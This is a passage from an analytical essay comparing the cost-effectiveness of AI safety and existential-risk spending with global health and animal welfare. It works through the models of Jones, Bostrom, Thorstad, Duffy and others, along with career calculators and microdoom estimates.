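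With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, this saves an expected 181,500 lives. US agencies assign a dollar value to each life saved, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. At the Department of Transportation's lowest value of $7 million, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, so the measures are worth their cost even when only their benefits are counted. With assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

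GiveWell's benchmark is much harder to meet. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 5 billion people saves an expected 5 million lives worldwide. At a total cost of $400 billion, that is $80,000 a life, or 15 to 27 times the benchmark. If the measures cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the cost is $16,000 a life, still about three to five times the benchmark.

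Their calculation also can't rank AI against the other risks, because they don't estimate how much each part of the package reduces risk. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, and most of the rest goes to pandemics. The package as a whole could pass whether the AI work is the best value in it or the worst.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, studies AI alone. In this economic model, a typical American divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. If $s$ is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

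$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\times\delta\times V$$

Here $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, $\delta$ is the risk, and $V$ is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million, $V$ is about 180.

Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, half of which spending can eliminate. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that eliminable part. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks from 0 to 2%, and placed no value on future generations. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65% of them, and the best amount averaged 8.1%. In a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero because the risk was very small or too hard to reduce.

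These percentages look too high for the model's own inputs. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 to each American, but the spending comes to about $134,000 each. The equation seems to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With all ten years of costs included, the first dollar in the baseline would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

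The general case for spending still holds if safety work is more effective than Jones assumed. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs each American about $8,500, which is worth paying if the spending lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points.

Even then, AI safety could be far from the best use of a donation. Only about one in 24 of the people protected by a lower extinction risk are American. A programme whose benefits to Americans only just cover its cost, at $10 million a life, therefore costs about $410,000 per life saved worldwide, or 75 to 140 times GiveWell's benchmark. Jones compares AI safety with ordinary consumption, but a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria prevention has already decided to give up that consumption. As Jones notes, the same framework could be applied to asteroids or climate change, and more than one of these risks could pass the test.

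### What people alive today could gain from advanced AI

MacAskill also worried about Alexander's approach because people who care only about their own generation might decide that the benefits of advanced AI outweigh its dangers, and try to speed it up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores that possibility in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He is best known for arguing that existential risk matters because of the vast number of people who might live in the future, but in this paper he considers only people who already exist.

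About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans, could cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, compared with an average of 40 remaining years today. If launching superintelligence has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

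$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97%. But the choice here is between launching now and never launching, and waiting a few years for safer AI may be better than either. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people die at a rate $m_0$ of 1/40 a year before the launch and $m_1$ of 1/1,400 after it. The risk of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and shrinks at a continuous rate $r$ as safety research advances. The best time to wait is

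$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the initial risk is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, it is about nine years.

The model overestimates how many people would die during a delay. Its annual death rate of 1/40 implies 200 million deaths in the first year, but the actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. A constant death rate can match the average remaining lifespan only if far too many people die early. With a rate of 0.8%, the best delay for a 20% risk rises from eight months to about 11 years.

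Bostrom's more detailed models add discounting, a better quality of life after the launch and faster safety progress once researchers can study the actual system. In these models, the best strategy is often to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Earlier, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) similarly found that people who care mostly about their own survival should accept larger risks from AI.

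In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström strongly criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations. He also doubts that most people would accept a substantial chance of dying soon in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk on their behalf. These are good reasons not to use the model to set policy. Responding to similar criticism, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the present-only view is correct, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view.

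The possible gains from AI matter most for work that tries to slow it down. If a successful launch would prevent all 62 million deaths that occur each year, delaying it by a year would lead to as many deaths among people alive today as raising the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. A one-year pause would therefore have to lower the risk by more than that to benefit people alive today. Technical research that makes AI safer without delaying it doesn't have this drawback.

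Longer lives would also weaken the objection about ageing, since a 70-year-old who survived the launch could gain about as many years as a child. But longer lives wouldn't multiply AI safety's lead over malaria prevention by 35, because a child saved from malaria today could live to benefit from the same medicine.

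## Simulations that limit how far into the future value counts

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone alive today would also prevent later generations from existing. Their contribution to AI risk's lead depends mostly on how many people they would contain. In a much-cited 2017 study of biological risk, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed that a population of 10 billion would live on Earth for another million years, which amounts to $10^{16}$ years of life. The 8 billion people alive today have about $4\times10^{11}$ years left, if each lives another 50. Counting the future years makes preventing extinction 25,000 times as valuable and raises Lifland's twelvefold lead for AI over global health to 300,000 to one.

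AI risk doesn't need such a long future to rank first. In the discussion of Lifland's post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Todd guessed that putting existential risk first requires valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one, or more. A much shorter future could contain that much value.

### Why constant risk makes the future short

A million more years of humanity is a safe assumption only if nothing else causes extinction first. David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, drops it and starts from a model by Toby Ord. Each century has the same value $v$ and the same probability $r$ of extinction, after which nothing of value happens. The expected value of the future is then

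$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand.

Now suppose a programme removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by $fr$. If it survives, it gets this century plus the expected future, which together are worth $v/r$. The programme is therefore worth

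$$fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv$$

Halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk, because the higher risk also leaves less of a future to save. Neither can be worth more than the value of one century. If we measure the cut in percentage points instead, each point is worth less when the risk is higher. Thorstad concludes that pessimism about existential risk, which people often give as a reason for working on it, counts against the claim that this work has astronomical value.

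AI risk could still rank first even if the future's value isn't astronomical. With 10 billion people and a constant risk of 20% per century, $v/r$ is five centuries, or $5\times10^{12}$ years of life. That is 12.5 times what people alive today have left, so Lifland's twelvefold lead becomes about 150-fold. Constant high risk therefore eliminates nearly all of the 300,000-fold lead, but the remaining 150-fold lead is larger than the hundredfold lead in 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide.

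Optimism about growth makes less difference when the risk is high. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries when the risk is 20% per century, compared with 495 when it is 2%. Longer-lasting programmes don't help much either. According to *High risk, low reward*, if every century has the same value, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

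### A dangerous period followed by safety

The value can be much larger if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. In Thorstad's version, the risk is $r$ for $N$ centuries and then drops permanently to $r_l$. A safe future is worth $V_{\text{safe}}=v(1-r_l)/r_l$, and a programme that removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk is worth

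$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right]+f\,r(1-r)^{N-1}\,V_{\text{safe}}$$

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and is always less than one century. The second is the product of the extra chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving the other dangerous ones, and the value of the safe future. The table shows the sum of the two terms, measured in centuries like this one, when the programme cuts a 20% risk by a tenth.

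| Risk per century after the danger passes | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk now has a large value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first person should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time.

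In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Arvo Muñoz Morán extends the model to work in years and allow many patterns of risk and growth. In one example, the risk is about 0.22% a year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and then 0.01% a year until the universe ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years raises the expected length of the future from 5,117 years to 5,145, a gain of 28.6 years. If the risk stayed at 0.22% a year throughout, the same reduction would add only about 2.5 years.

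A more realistic programme removes one ten-thousandth of the existing risk for five years. The next table gives its value, measured in years of life in a world like today's. Cubic growth is a common way to model settlement spreading through space, and logistic growth is exponential until it approaches a ceiling.

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
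|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 180 |
| High, then low | 0.009 | 0.9 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 0.7 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Declining exponentially | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 203 |

With no growth, a sharp drop in risk raises the programme's value from about four hours to about three days. Adding cubic growth raises it to tens of thousands of years. The exponential decline in risk in the simulation is too gradual to make much difference, and a second dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth. Logistic growth gives a large value even when the risk never falls, so Muñoz Morán's results depend at least as much on growth as on risk.

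A programme's value also depends on its persistence, or how long it keeps the risk down. With constant risk and no growth, a programme whose effect lasts 50 years is worth 47 times as much as one whose effect lasts one year. But Muñoz Morán doubts that many effects would last longer than 50 years, because politics and technology change and because someone else would probably have done the same thing later.

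### Whether risk will fall

Thorstad considers several reasons to expect risk to fall and finds them too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by becoming more united. Uniting the world would give leaders more reason to prevent extinction, because a country that acts for its own citizens ignores most of the people extinction would kill. But compared with a country that has 5% of the world's population, a united world would make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important to whoever is in charge. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, people value extra consumption less as they get richer, and eventually spend enough on safety to drive the risk toward zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments, but objects that the model's risk comes from consumption, whereas the dangers people fear most come from technology. The model also assumes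 that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they have never done.

The argument that matters most for AI is that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this argument only in a footnote and leaves it for elsewhere. If it is right, the dangerous period could end this century, and removing a tenth of a 20% risk would be worth 20 centuries if the later risk were 0.1%, or 200 if it were 0.01%. But control by a single entity is very close to the concentration of power that 80,000 Hours ranks beside loss of control. The argument also wouldn't strengthen the case for ranking AI above pandemics, since people who die in a pandemic before such a system exists never reach the safe period.

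A forum reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that expected value stays very large unless we are almost certain that risk will never fall close to zero. The table of dangerous centuries supports this. If risk never falls, the programme is worth 0.1 centuries. A 1% chance that risk falls to 0.01% after two dangerous centuries adds 1.6 centuries, making the programme 17 times as valuable. Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, cites Nick Beckstead's view that a very high or very low estimate of our chance of surviving for a billion years would be overconfident.

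These replies are correct about the mean. But most of the value then depends on a scenario that the donor considers 99% likely to be false, and on a guess about how low the risk would fall if it were true. A tenfold error in that guess changes the mean almost tenfold. Anyone who shrinks speculative estimates, or gives extra weight to the chance of achieving nothing, will therefore discount this part of AI's lead more than the part that comes from the next few centuries.

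### How many people there will be

The value of the future depends on how many people live in each generation as well as on how long humanity survives. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) criticises estimates that assume the Earth, or the galaxy, will hold as many people as it can support. Fertility is below two children per woman in most rich countries, and there is no clear evidence that it will recover. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if it settles at 1.66 worldwide, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. If 30 billion people each lived 80 years, they would have about six times as many years of life as people alive today have left. That would raise Lifland's lead to about 84-fold before any allowance for other risks, but wouldn't make it astronomical.

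Space settlement could change this. Christian Tarsney modelled humanity expanding in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and compared spending a million dollars on reducing extinction risk with spending it on a sure gain of 10,000 healthy years of life. Spending on extinction risk was better if the later risk of extinction was below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad then assumed that settlers take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, and the threshold fell to about 0.15%.

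Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, accept that future people count equally but question two assumptions about population. The first is that humanity would recover its numbers after any catastrophe short of extinction. The second is that saving lives is the cheapest way to increase the long-run population, when permanently expanding the supply of natural resources might do more. If populations don't recover, saving a child from malaria also leads to descendants who wouldn't otherwise exist, so estimates of the value of global health work should include future people too. Calculations that count future generations only for AI would then overstate its lead.

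### Whether the long-term future is good

All of these calculations treat a longer future as a better one, which Nicholas Kruus (2025) questions in *Axiological Cluelessness*. In the strong form of Kruus's argument, we know nothing about whether life thousands or millions of years from now will contain more good than bad. Economic and political forecasts become unreliable within about ten years, and for every possible utopia there is an equally plausible dystopia. Good and bad futures are then equally likely, so their values cancel and the expected value of the long-term future is zero, which leaves only deaths among people alive today to count.

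Kruus applies this to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's proposal to spend $250 billion on biosecurity to remove 1% of the biological risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie made six estimates of the cost per year of life saved, most of them below the roughly $100 that GiveWell's top charities spend. After Kruus's change, only one of the six is below $100, at about $32, and the highest is about $395,000.

Even these costs appear too low. They match a calculation that multiplies by the 99% of the risk that would remain instead of the 1% the programme would remove. With 1%, the six estimates range from about $3,100 to $39 million, and the programme is less cost-effective than GiveWell's charities on all of them.

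The same error affects Kruus's more reassuring result. Kruus found that if we put the chance of a good future at 50.1% instead of 50%, biosecurity beats GiveWell's charities on four of the six estimates. With the 1% figure, the chance has to be about 81% to get the same result. The expected value of the future grows quickly as the chance rises above 50%, but it has to grow a lot before a programme this expensive beats GiveWell's charities.

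The result doesn't transfer directly to AI. Removing the long-term future leaves only people alive today. AI safety already beats global health on that count with Lifland's inputs, because he assumed it costs much less than $250 billion. Some AI work would also keep its long-term value. Kruus quotes a reply by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that AI could lock in the values of a civilisation that will last a very long time either way. Making that civilisation better is worthwhile even if the average future is bad. This defence applies to preventing a permanent dictatorship, but much less to preventing simple extinction.

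An exactly even chance is also hard to defend, because people try to make their lives better and we have at least a little reason to expect some of them to succeed. But a donor whose whole case depends on whether the chance is 50% or 51% is relying on a judgement that nobody can check.

### The next 120 to 180 years

Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, avoided most of these questions in a 2023 study by counting only the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until our grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren die. She counts everyone in that period equally and assumes that population and quality of life stay close to today's. She gives no weight to animals when valuing the prevention of a catastrophe.

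Duffy's study describes twelve hypothetical projects that cost $100 million each and covers existential risk in general, not just risk from AI. Each project has a probability of changing the risk at all, a probability that any change is for the better, and sizes for the benefit if it succeeds and the harm if it backfires. These four illustrate the range, with risk reductions in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per $1 billion.

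| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Reduction if it succeeds | Average reduction | Healthy years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50 to 150 | 6.9 | 806 |

In scenarios 1 and 9, the harm from backfiring is between 10% and 100% of the benefit from success. In scenarios 4 and 7, it is at most 60%.

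In the nine of twelve scenarios that Duffy considers at least possible, $1,000 produces from 13 to 844 healthy years. In the other three, which Duffy calls implausible, it produces from 6,320 to 67,125, but these scenarios assume that $1 billion can remove at least half a percentage point of risk. The same $1,000 spent on bed nets through the Against Malaria Foundation, one of GiveWell's top charities, produces 19.1 healthy years.

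We can roughly reproduce these numbers. Eight billion people living for 150 years have 1.2 trillion years of life in total, so removing one basis point of risk saves 120 million years. If that costs $1 billion, each $1,000 saves 120 years. To be ten times as cost-effective as bed nets, existential risk work must save 191 years per $1,000, which requires removing about 1.6 basis points per $1 billion. Duffy, who also modelled smaller catastrophes, puts the threshold at about 1.5. By the same arithmetic, existential risk work matches bed nets at about 0.16 basis points per $1 billion and is a hundred times as cost-effective at about 16.

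The threshold of 1.5 basis points per $1 billion is easier for AI projects to reach if there is more risk to remove. If AI has a 3% chance of causing extinction, as the median expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought, each $1 billion has to eliminate 0.5% of that risk, compared with 4% if the chance is 0.38%, as the superforecasters thought. Lifland's inputs imply 3.3 basis points per $1 billion, which would give AI about a twentyfold lead over bed nets. A hundredfold lead would take 16 basis points, and none of Duffy's plausible scenarios comes close to that, so it would require either counting people who live after our great-great-grandchildren or finding unusually effective projects.

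The comparison with animals depends much more on moral weights. Duffy converts a hen's suffering into human terms using its welfare range, a measure of how good or bad its life can be compared with a human's. Rethink Priorities estimates that a sentient hen's range is 0.02 to 1 times a human's, with a mean of 0.29. With those weights, campaigns for cage-free eggs produce the equivalent of 1,132 healthy human years per $1,000, more than any plausible scenario for existential risk. With ranges of 0.01 to 0.04, the campaigns produce 73, which is still more than scenario 1 and almost four times as much as bed nets, but less than a tenth as much as scenario 7.

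Estimates for shrimp welfare vary even more. A hypothetical programme to reduce ammonia in shrimp farms produces 1,471 years with Rethink Priorities' weights and 18.5 with much lower ones. Stunning shrimp before slaughter produces 38 years with Rethink Priorities' weights and 0.5 with the lower ones. Duffy assumes a 20 to 70% chance that shrimp are sentient, compared with 75 to 95% for hens.

Animal welfare falls behind existential risk work when the benefits of reducing risk last longer. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a companion report by Duffy, uses two longer horizons. If a project's benefits last 100 to 1,000 years, existential risk work and the best animal work are about equally cost-effective. If they last 10,000 to 100,000 years, existential risk work is between five and about a hundred times better. This agrees with 80,000 Hours' explanation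 that AI ranks above factory farming because of its long-term effects.

### Three kinds of risk aversion

A 1% chance of saving 1,200 people has a higher expected value than a 99% chance of saving 10, since the averages are 12 and 9.9 lives saved. Many people would still choose the 99% chance. *Causes and uncertainty*, Rethink Priorities' overview of the series that includes Duffy's reports, distinguishes three attitudes that could lead someone not to maximize expected value.

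**Aversion to the worst outcomes** gives extra weight to the worst states of the world. It favours work on existential risk, because extinction is one of those states, and animal welfare, if billions of hens are already suffering badly. In Duffy's study, cage-free campaigns therefore remained competitive with most or all of the plausible risk projects.

A donor with **difference-making risk aversion** gives extra weight to the chance that their money achieves nothing or does harm. They care more about whether their donation helped the world survive than about whether the world survives.

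**Ambiguity aversion** means rating a bet lower when its probabilities are uncertain. A malaria charity can estimate its success rate from trials, but an AI safety funder has to guess.

Difference-making aversion does the most damage to existential risk work. One of Duffy's models adapts a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and shifts weight toward the worst. We can see how it works with the simple weighting function $w(x)=x^k$, where $k=1$ means no risk aversion. If a project has a probability $p$ of preventing a catastrophe and a probability $q$ of causing one, its value, measured in catastrophes prevented, is

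$$w(p)-\left[1-w(1-q)\right]\approx p^k-kq$$

Suppose $p$ is 20 in a million and $q$ is 7 in a million, so the project is clearly good on average. If $k$ is 1.1, the benefit shrinks to 6.8 in a million and the harm grows to 7.7 in a million, which makes the project worse than doing nothing. A $k$ of 1.1 is very slight risk aversion. Someone with that value would give up saving 10 people for certain for at least a 1.5% chance of saving 1,000, whereas a risk-neutral person would require 1%.

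Duffy likewise found that every project with a 45% chance of doing harm, if it had any effect, became net-negative under slight difference-making aversion. Projects with a 10% chance of doing harm remained positive under slight to moderate aversion, but most of them lost their tenfold lead over bed nets. In the companion report, Rethink Priorities found that someone who required at least a 3% chance of saving the 1,000 people wouldn't fund any of the existential risk projects it considered.

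This should worry donors to AI safety in particular, since research that makes models more controllable can also make them more profitable to scale up. But the result depends on treating each donation separately. Suppose a thousand projects like the one above could be funded together, with a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.7% chance of causing one. With $k=1.1$, the weighted chances are 1.35% for the benefit and 0.77% for the harm, so a donor with the same attitude would approve the whole programme but reject each project in it. People who mainly want humanity to survive have little reason to let their decision depend on how they group the donations.

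Duffy also tried a milder version, in which lowering the probability of a catastrophe counts as making a difference even if no catastrophe was coming. The donor is then averse only to uncertainty about how much the probability changed. Scenarios 7 and 9 have almost the same average value, but scenario 7 stayed ahead of bed nets even at the higher level of aversion, while projects as uncertain as scenario 9 typically became net-negative. For this kind of donor, evidence that an AI project is unlikely to backfire can matter more than a higher estimate of its benefits.

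### Assumptions that favour each side

Several of Duffy's assumptions favor work on existential risk. Duffy assumes that every project reduces risk on average, and that a project that backfires raises the risk by no more, and usually by less, than success would have lowered it. Even in the cautious scenarios, spending $100 million has a 20% chance of changing the risk to humanity, which Duffy considers fairly high.

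Other assumptions favor the alternatives. Duffy assumes that global health and animal work have little chance of doing harm, and that $100 million spent on global health, or on animals if they are sentient, certainly has some effect. The higher animal weights assume hedonism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter to welfare. The cage-free figures assume that the campaigns' cost-effectiveness has fallen by no more than about 20 to 60% in recent years.

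The model also leaves out indirect effects, such as the farmed animals that people saved from malaria go on to eat, and assumes that each dollar does as much good as the one before. That last assumption could matter more than any of the others. In Scenario 7, spending on existential risk does 44 times as much good per dollar as bed nets. If later spending on existential risk is less effective than the first billion dollars by a factor of 10, the low end of Todd's guess, it does only about four times as much good as bed nets. If the factor is 100, bed nets do more good per dollar.

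## Cost-effectiveness estimates for specific AI safety work

The projects in Duffy's study were hypothetical and covered every kind of existential risk. Other analysts have estimated the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work directly, including that of a single researcher's career. Clatterbuck argues in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) that the chance of a project backfiring matters most when its benefits would be modest. The value of taking a job or making a grant also depends on whether another person or donor would have done the same thing.

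An analyst who starts from a score for the whole cause can easily count failures twice. If doubling the field's resources would remove 1% of the risk, that 1% is an average over all the projects the money would fund, including the useless and harmful ones. A further discount for failure makes sense only if the 1% is conditional on the work succeeding.

### One researcher's career

In 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania was choosing between AI safety research and starting a company to give away the profits. With help from the AI model Claude, the student built a calculator for the good that one more early-career safety researcher would do, using inputs meant to be cautious. We can combine the main ones as

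$$\text{lives saved}=r\times k\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{q}{Q}\right)\times c\times N$$

Here $r$ is the risk of an AI catastrophe, which the student put at 0.75%, between the superforecasters' estimate and the AI experts'. Each doubling of all the safety research ever done removes a share $k$, set at 5%, of that risk. The researcher contributes $q$ years of work to a field total of $Q$, about 15,000 years. The counterfactual share $c$, set at 30%, is the share of the researcher's work that nobody else would have done, and $N$ is the number of people at stake, about 90 billion.

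The student would graduate in May 2029 and assumed that safety research stops mattering once AGI arrives, around 2033 on the default forecast, which leaves a career of 3.6 years. Junior researchers also produce less than average, so each of the first two years counts as 0.3 of a year and each later year as 0.7, for a total of 1.7. If AGI arrived before the student graduated, the career would be worth nothing on this model.

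The 90 billion figure includes people in future generations, but not an astronomical number of them. With 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, we can expect about 165 billion future people. The student gave a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent. Half of 165 billion, plus the 8 billion people alive today, is about 90 billion.

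In the published result, the career does as much good as donating $13.6 million to GiveWell's charities, which would save 3,400 lives at $4,000 each. After a discount on health donations, matching the career would require donating $5.1 million a year from graduation until AGI.

With the inputs as described, the formula above gives about 1,650 lives, worth $6.6 million, which is half the published total. In a later comment, the student quoted 7% per doubling instead of 5%, which would explain part of the gap. The next table scales the published figure, so all its entries may be about twice as high as they should be.

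| Input changed | Default | New value | Equivalent donation per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | $5.1 million |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.75% | 0.38% | $2.6 million |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.75% | 3% | $20 million |
| Risk removed per doubling | 5% | 3% | $3.1 million |
| Risk removed per doubling | 5% | 10% | $10 million |
| Counterfactual share | 30% | 10% | $1.7 million |
| Discount on health donations | 26% | none | $3.8 million |
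| People at stake | 90 billion | 8 billion | $450,000 |

Counting only people alive today makes the largest difference, cutting the estimate elevenfold. The career still looks good by that standard, since few people could donate even $450,000 a year. But the cuts multiply, so if we use all the less favourable values in the table at once, the career is worth about $34,000 a year in donations, which a well-paid professional could afford. The student thought that rejecting AI safety would require several sceptical beliefs, and that holding them all would be overconfident. This argument is reasonable if we aren't sure of any of them, but it's less persuasive about the value of future people, since a donor can decide to count only the present generation without making any forecast.

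### The discount on health donations

The student lowered the value of health donations to 74% of their original value because AGI might arrive soon. The calculator gives a 28.5% chance that AGI arrives soon and goes well, in which case AI soon ends malaria and the donation keeps 10% of its value. It also gives a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe, in which a child saved at age two lives two more years instead of 58. In the remaining 71.3% of cases, the donation keeps its full value.

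This discount makes sense for money that reaches a charity after AI has made its work unnecessary, but much less sense for money spent earlier. A cure in 2033 can't save a child who would die of malaria in 2030, and if the child survives until then, AI may extend their life. Someone who donates while malaria is still killing children should therefore ignore most of the discount, and doing so lowers the default result to about $3.8 million a year.

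### From careers to dollars

The $5.1 million figure comes from comparing what one person could do in two careers, so it doesn't show how much more cost-effective one cause is than another. For that we also need the cost of employing the researcher, which we assume is $200,000 a year. The published 3,400 lives then cost about $210 each, which makes the work about 19 times as cost-effective as saving a life for $4,000. If we count only people alive today, each life costs about $2,400 and the work is 1.7 times as cost-effective. If we also recalculate from the stated inputs instead of using the published total, the career saves only about 150 people alive today, at about $4,900 each, which makes AI safety slightly less cost-effective than saving a life for $4,000.

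A donor may have more effect than this if the money creates a post that wouldn't otherwise exist. The 30% share reflects the student's judgement of the chance that someone equally good would have taken the job. The supporting evidence is that applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people working in research grows only 1.25-fold. This could mean that suitable people are scarce, or equally that more and more applicants compete for each place, which would make each applicant easier to replace.

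One commenter on the calculator also pointed out that the student could start a company and donate to AI safety instead of to GiveWell. If one researcher does as much good as millions of dollars in health donations, an entrepreneur who funds five researchers does a lot of good too. So a high value for safety research is a weaker argument for becoming a researcher than it seems.

### Microdooms and other estimates

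A set of models from 2023 gives much larger numbers. They measure work in microdooms averted, where a microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Averting one microdoom saves an expected 8,000 people alive today.

In the model with diminishing returns, a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and progress depends on the logarithm of the workforce. With $n$ people in the field, one more averts

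$$\frac{0.2}{n\ln(100{,}000)}$$

This is about 49 microdooms each for the 350 people then in the field, or about 16 each for the 1,100 counted in 2025. In a second model, growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people reduces the risk by 10 percentage points. Dividing that reduction evenly among the people added gives about 10 microdooms each.

A third model assumes that the existing 350 people together lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them produce 90% of the effect. The average is then 286 microdooms per person, but the median is only 31, and a newcomer can't know in advance whether they will be in the top tenth. Dividing the field's total effect by its size also overestimates what an extra person adds, since the field would do most of its useful work without them.

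These models make very optimistic assumptions about what safety research can do. In the model with diminishing returns, the first 350 people cut the risk by about 10 percentage points, and each doubling of the field cuts it by another 1.2 points. One doubling therefore removes more than the entire 0.75% risk in the student's calculator. In that calculator, one career averts less than 0.04 microdooms.

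An older informal calculation gives a result closer to the calculator's. It estimates the effect of spending $500 million, roughly enough to double what Open Philanthropy had put into AI safety at the time. It multiplies an 80% chance of AGI in our lifetimes, a 5% chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe, a 10% chance that the catastrophe means extinction, and the share of the alignment problem that the money would solve, put at 1%. This gives a reduction in extinction risk of four in 100,000, equivalent to saving 320,000 lives at about $1,600 each. One person replied that the 5% and 10% were too low, but also that the next $500 million would probably achieve less than the first.

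The most detailed published estimate comes from Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. They assumed that doubling all work on AI safety would avert 0.1% to 10% of the bad outcomes, with a mean of 3%, and that about 500 people would be in the field when dangerous systems arrived. Dividing 3% by 500 people gives 0.006% each. They multiplied this by 1.4, because with logarithmic returns the next researcher achieves more than the average of the next 500, and by 2.3, because each newcomer attracts others. Given their average estimate of about 5.4% for the risk of catastrophe, one career lowers the probability by about one in 100,000. At an average cost of $6 million per career, and with 8 billion lives at risk, that is roughly $70 per life saved.

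Their full simulation gave $16 to $12,000 per present life, assuming 9 billion people would die. The low end is about 200 to 340 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark, while the high end is two to four times less cost-effective. Two of the inputs also favour AI safety. The field has already passed 1,100 people and, as Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge, the extra researchers each newcomer attracts need salaries too. Correcting both inputs raises the $70 figure to about $360, close to Lifland's $375.

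The table converts these estimates to the same units, assuming a population of 8 billion and, for the microdoom models, a cost of $6 million per career.

| Estimate | Basis points removed per $1 billion | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| Career calculator, $200,000 a year | 0.5 | $2,400 |
| Doubling Open Philanthropy's funding | 0.8 | $1,600 |
| Range for effective risk projects, reported by Clatterbuck | 0.1 to 10 | $125 to $12,500 |
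| Microdooms, even returns | 17 | $75 |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, average inputs | 18 | $70 |
| Microdooms, diminishing returns with 350 people | 82 | $15 |

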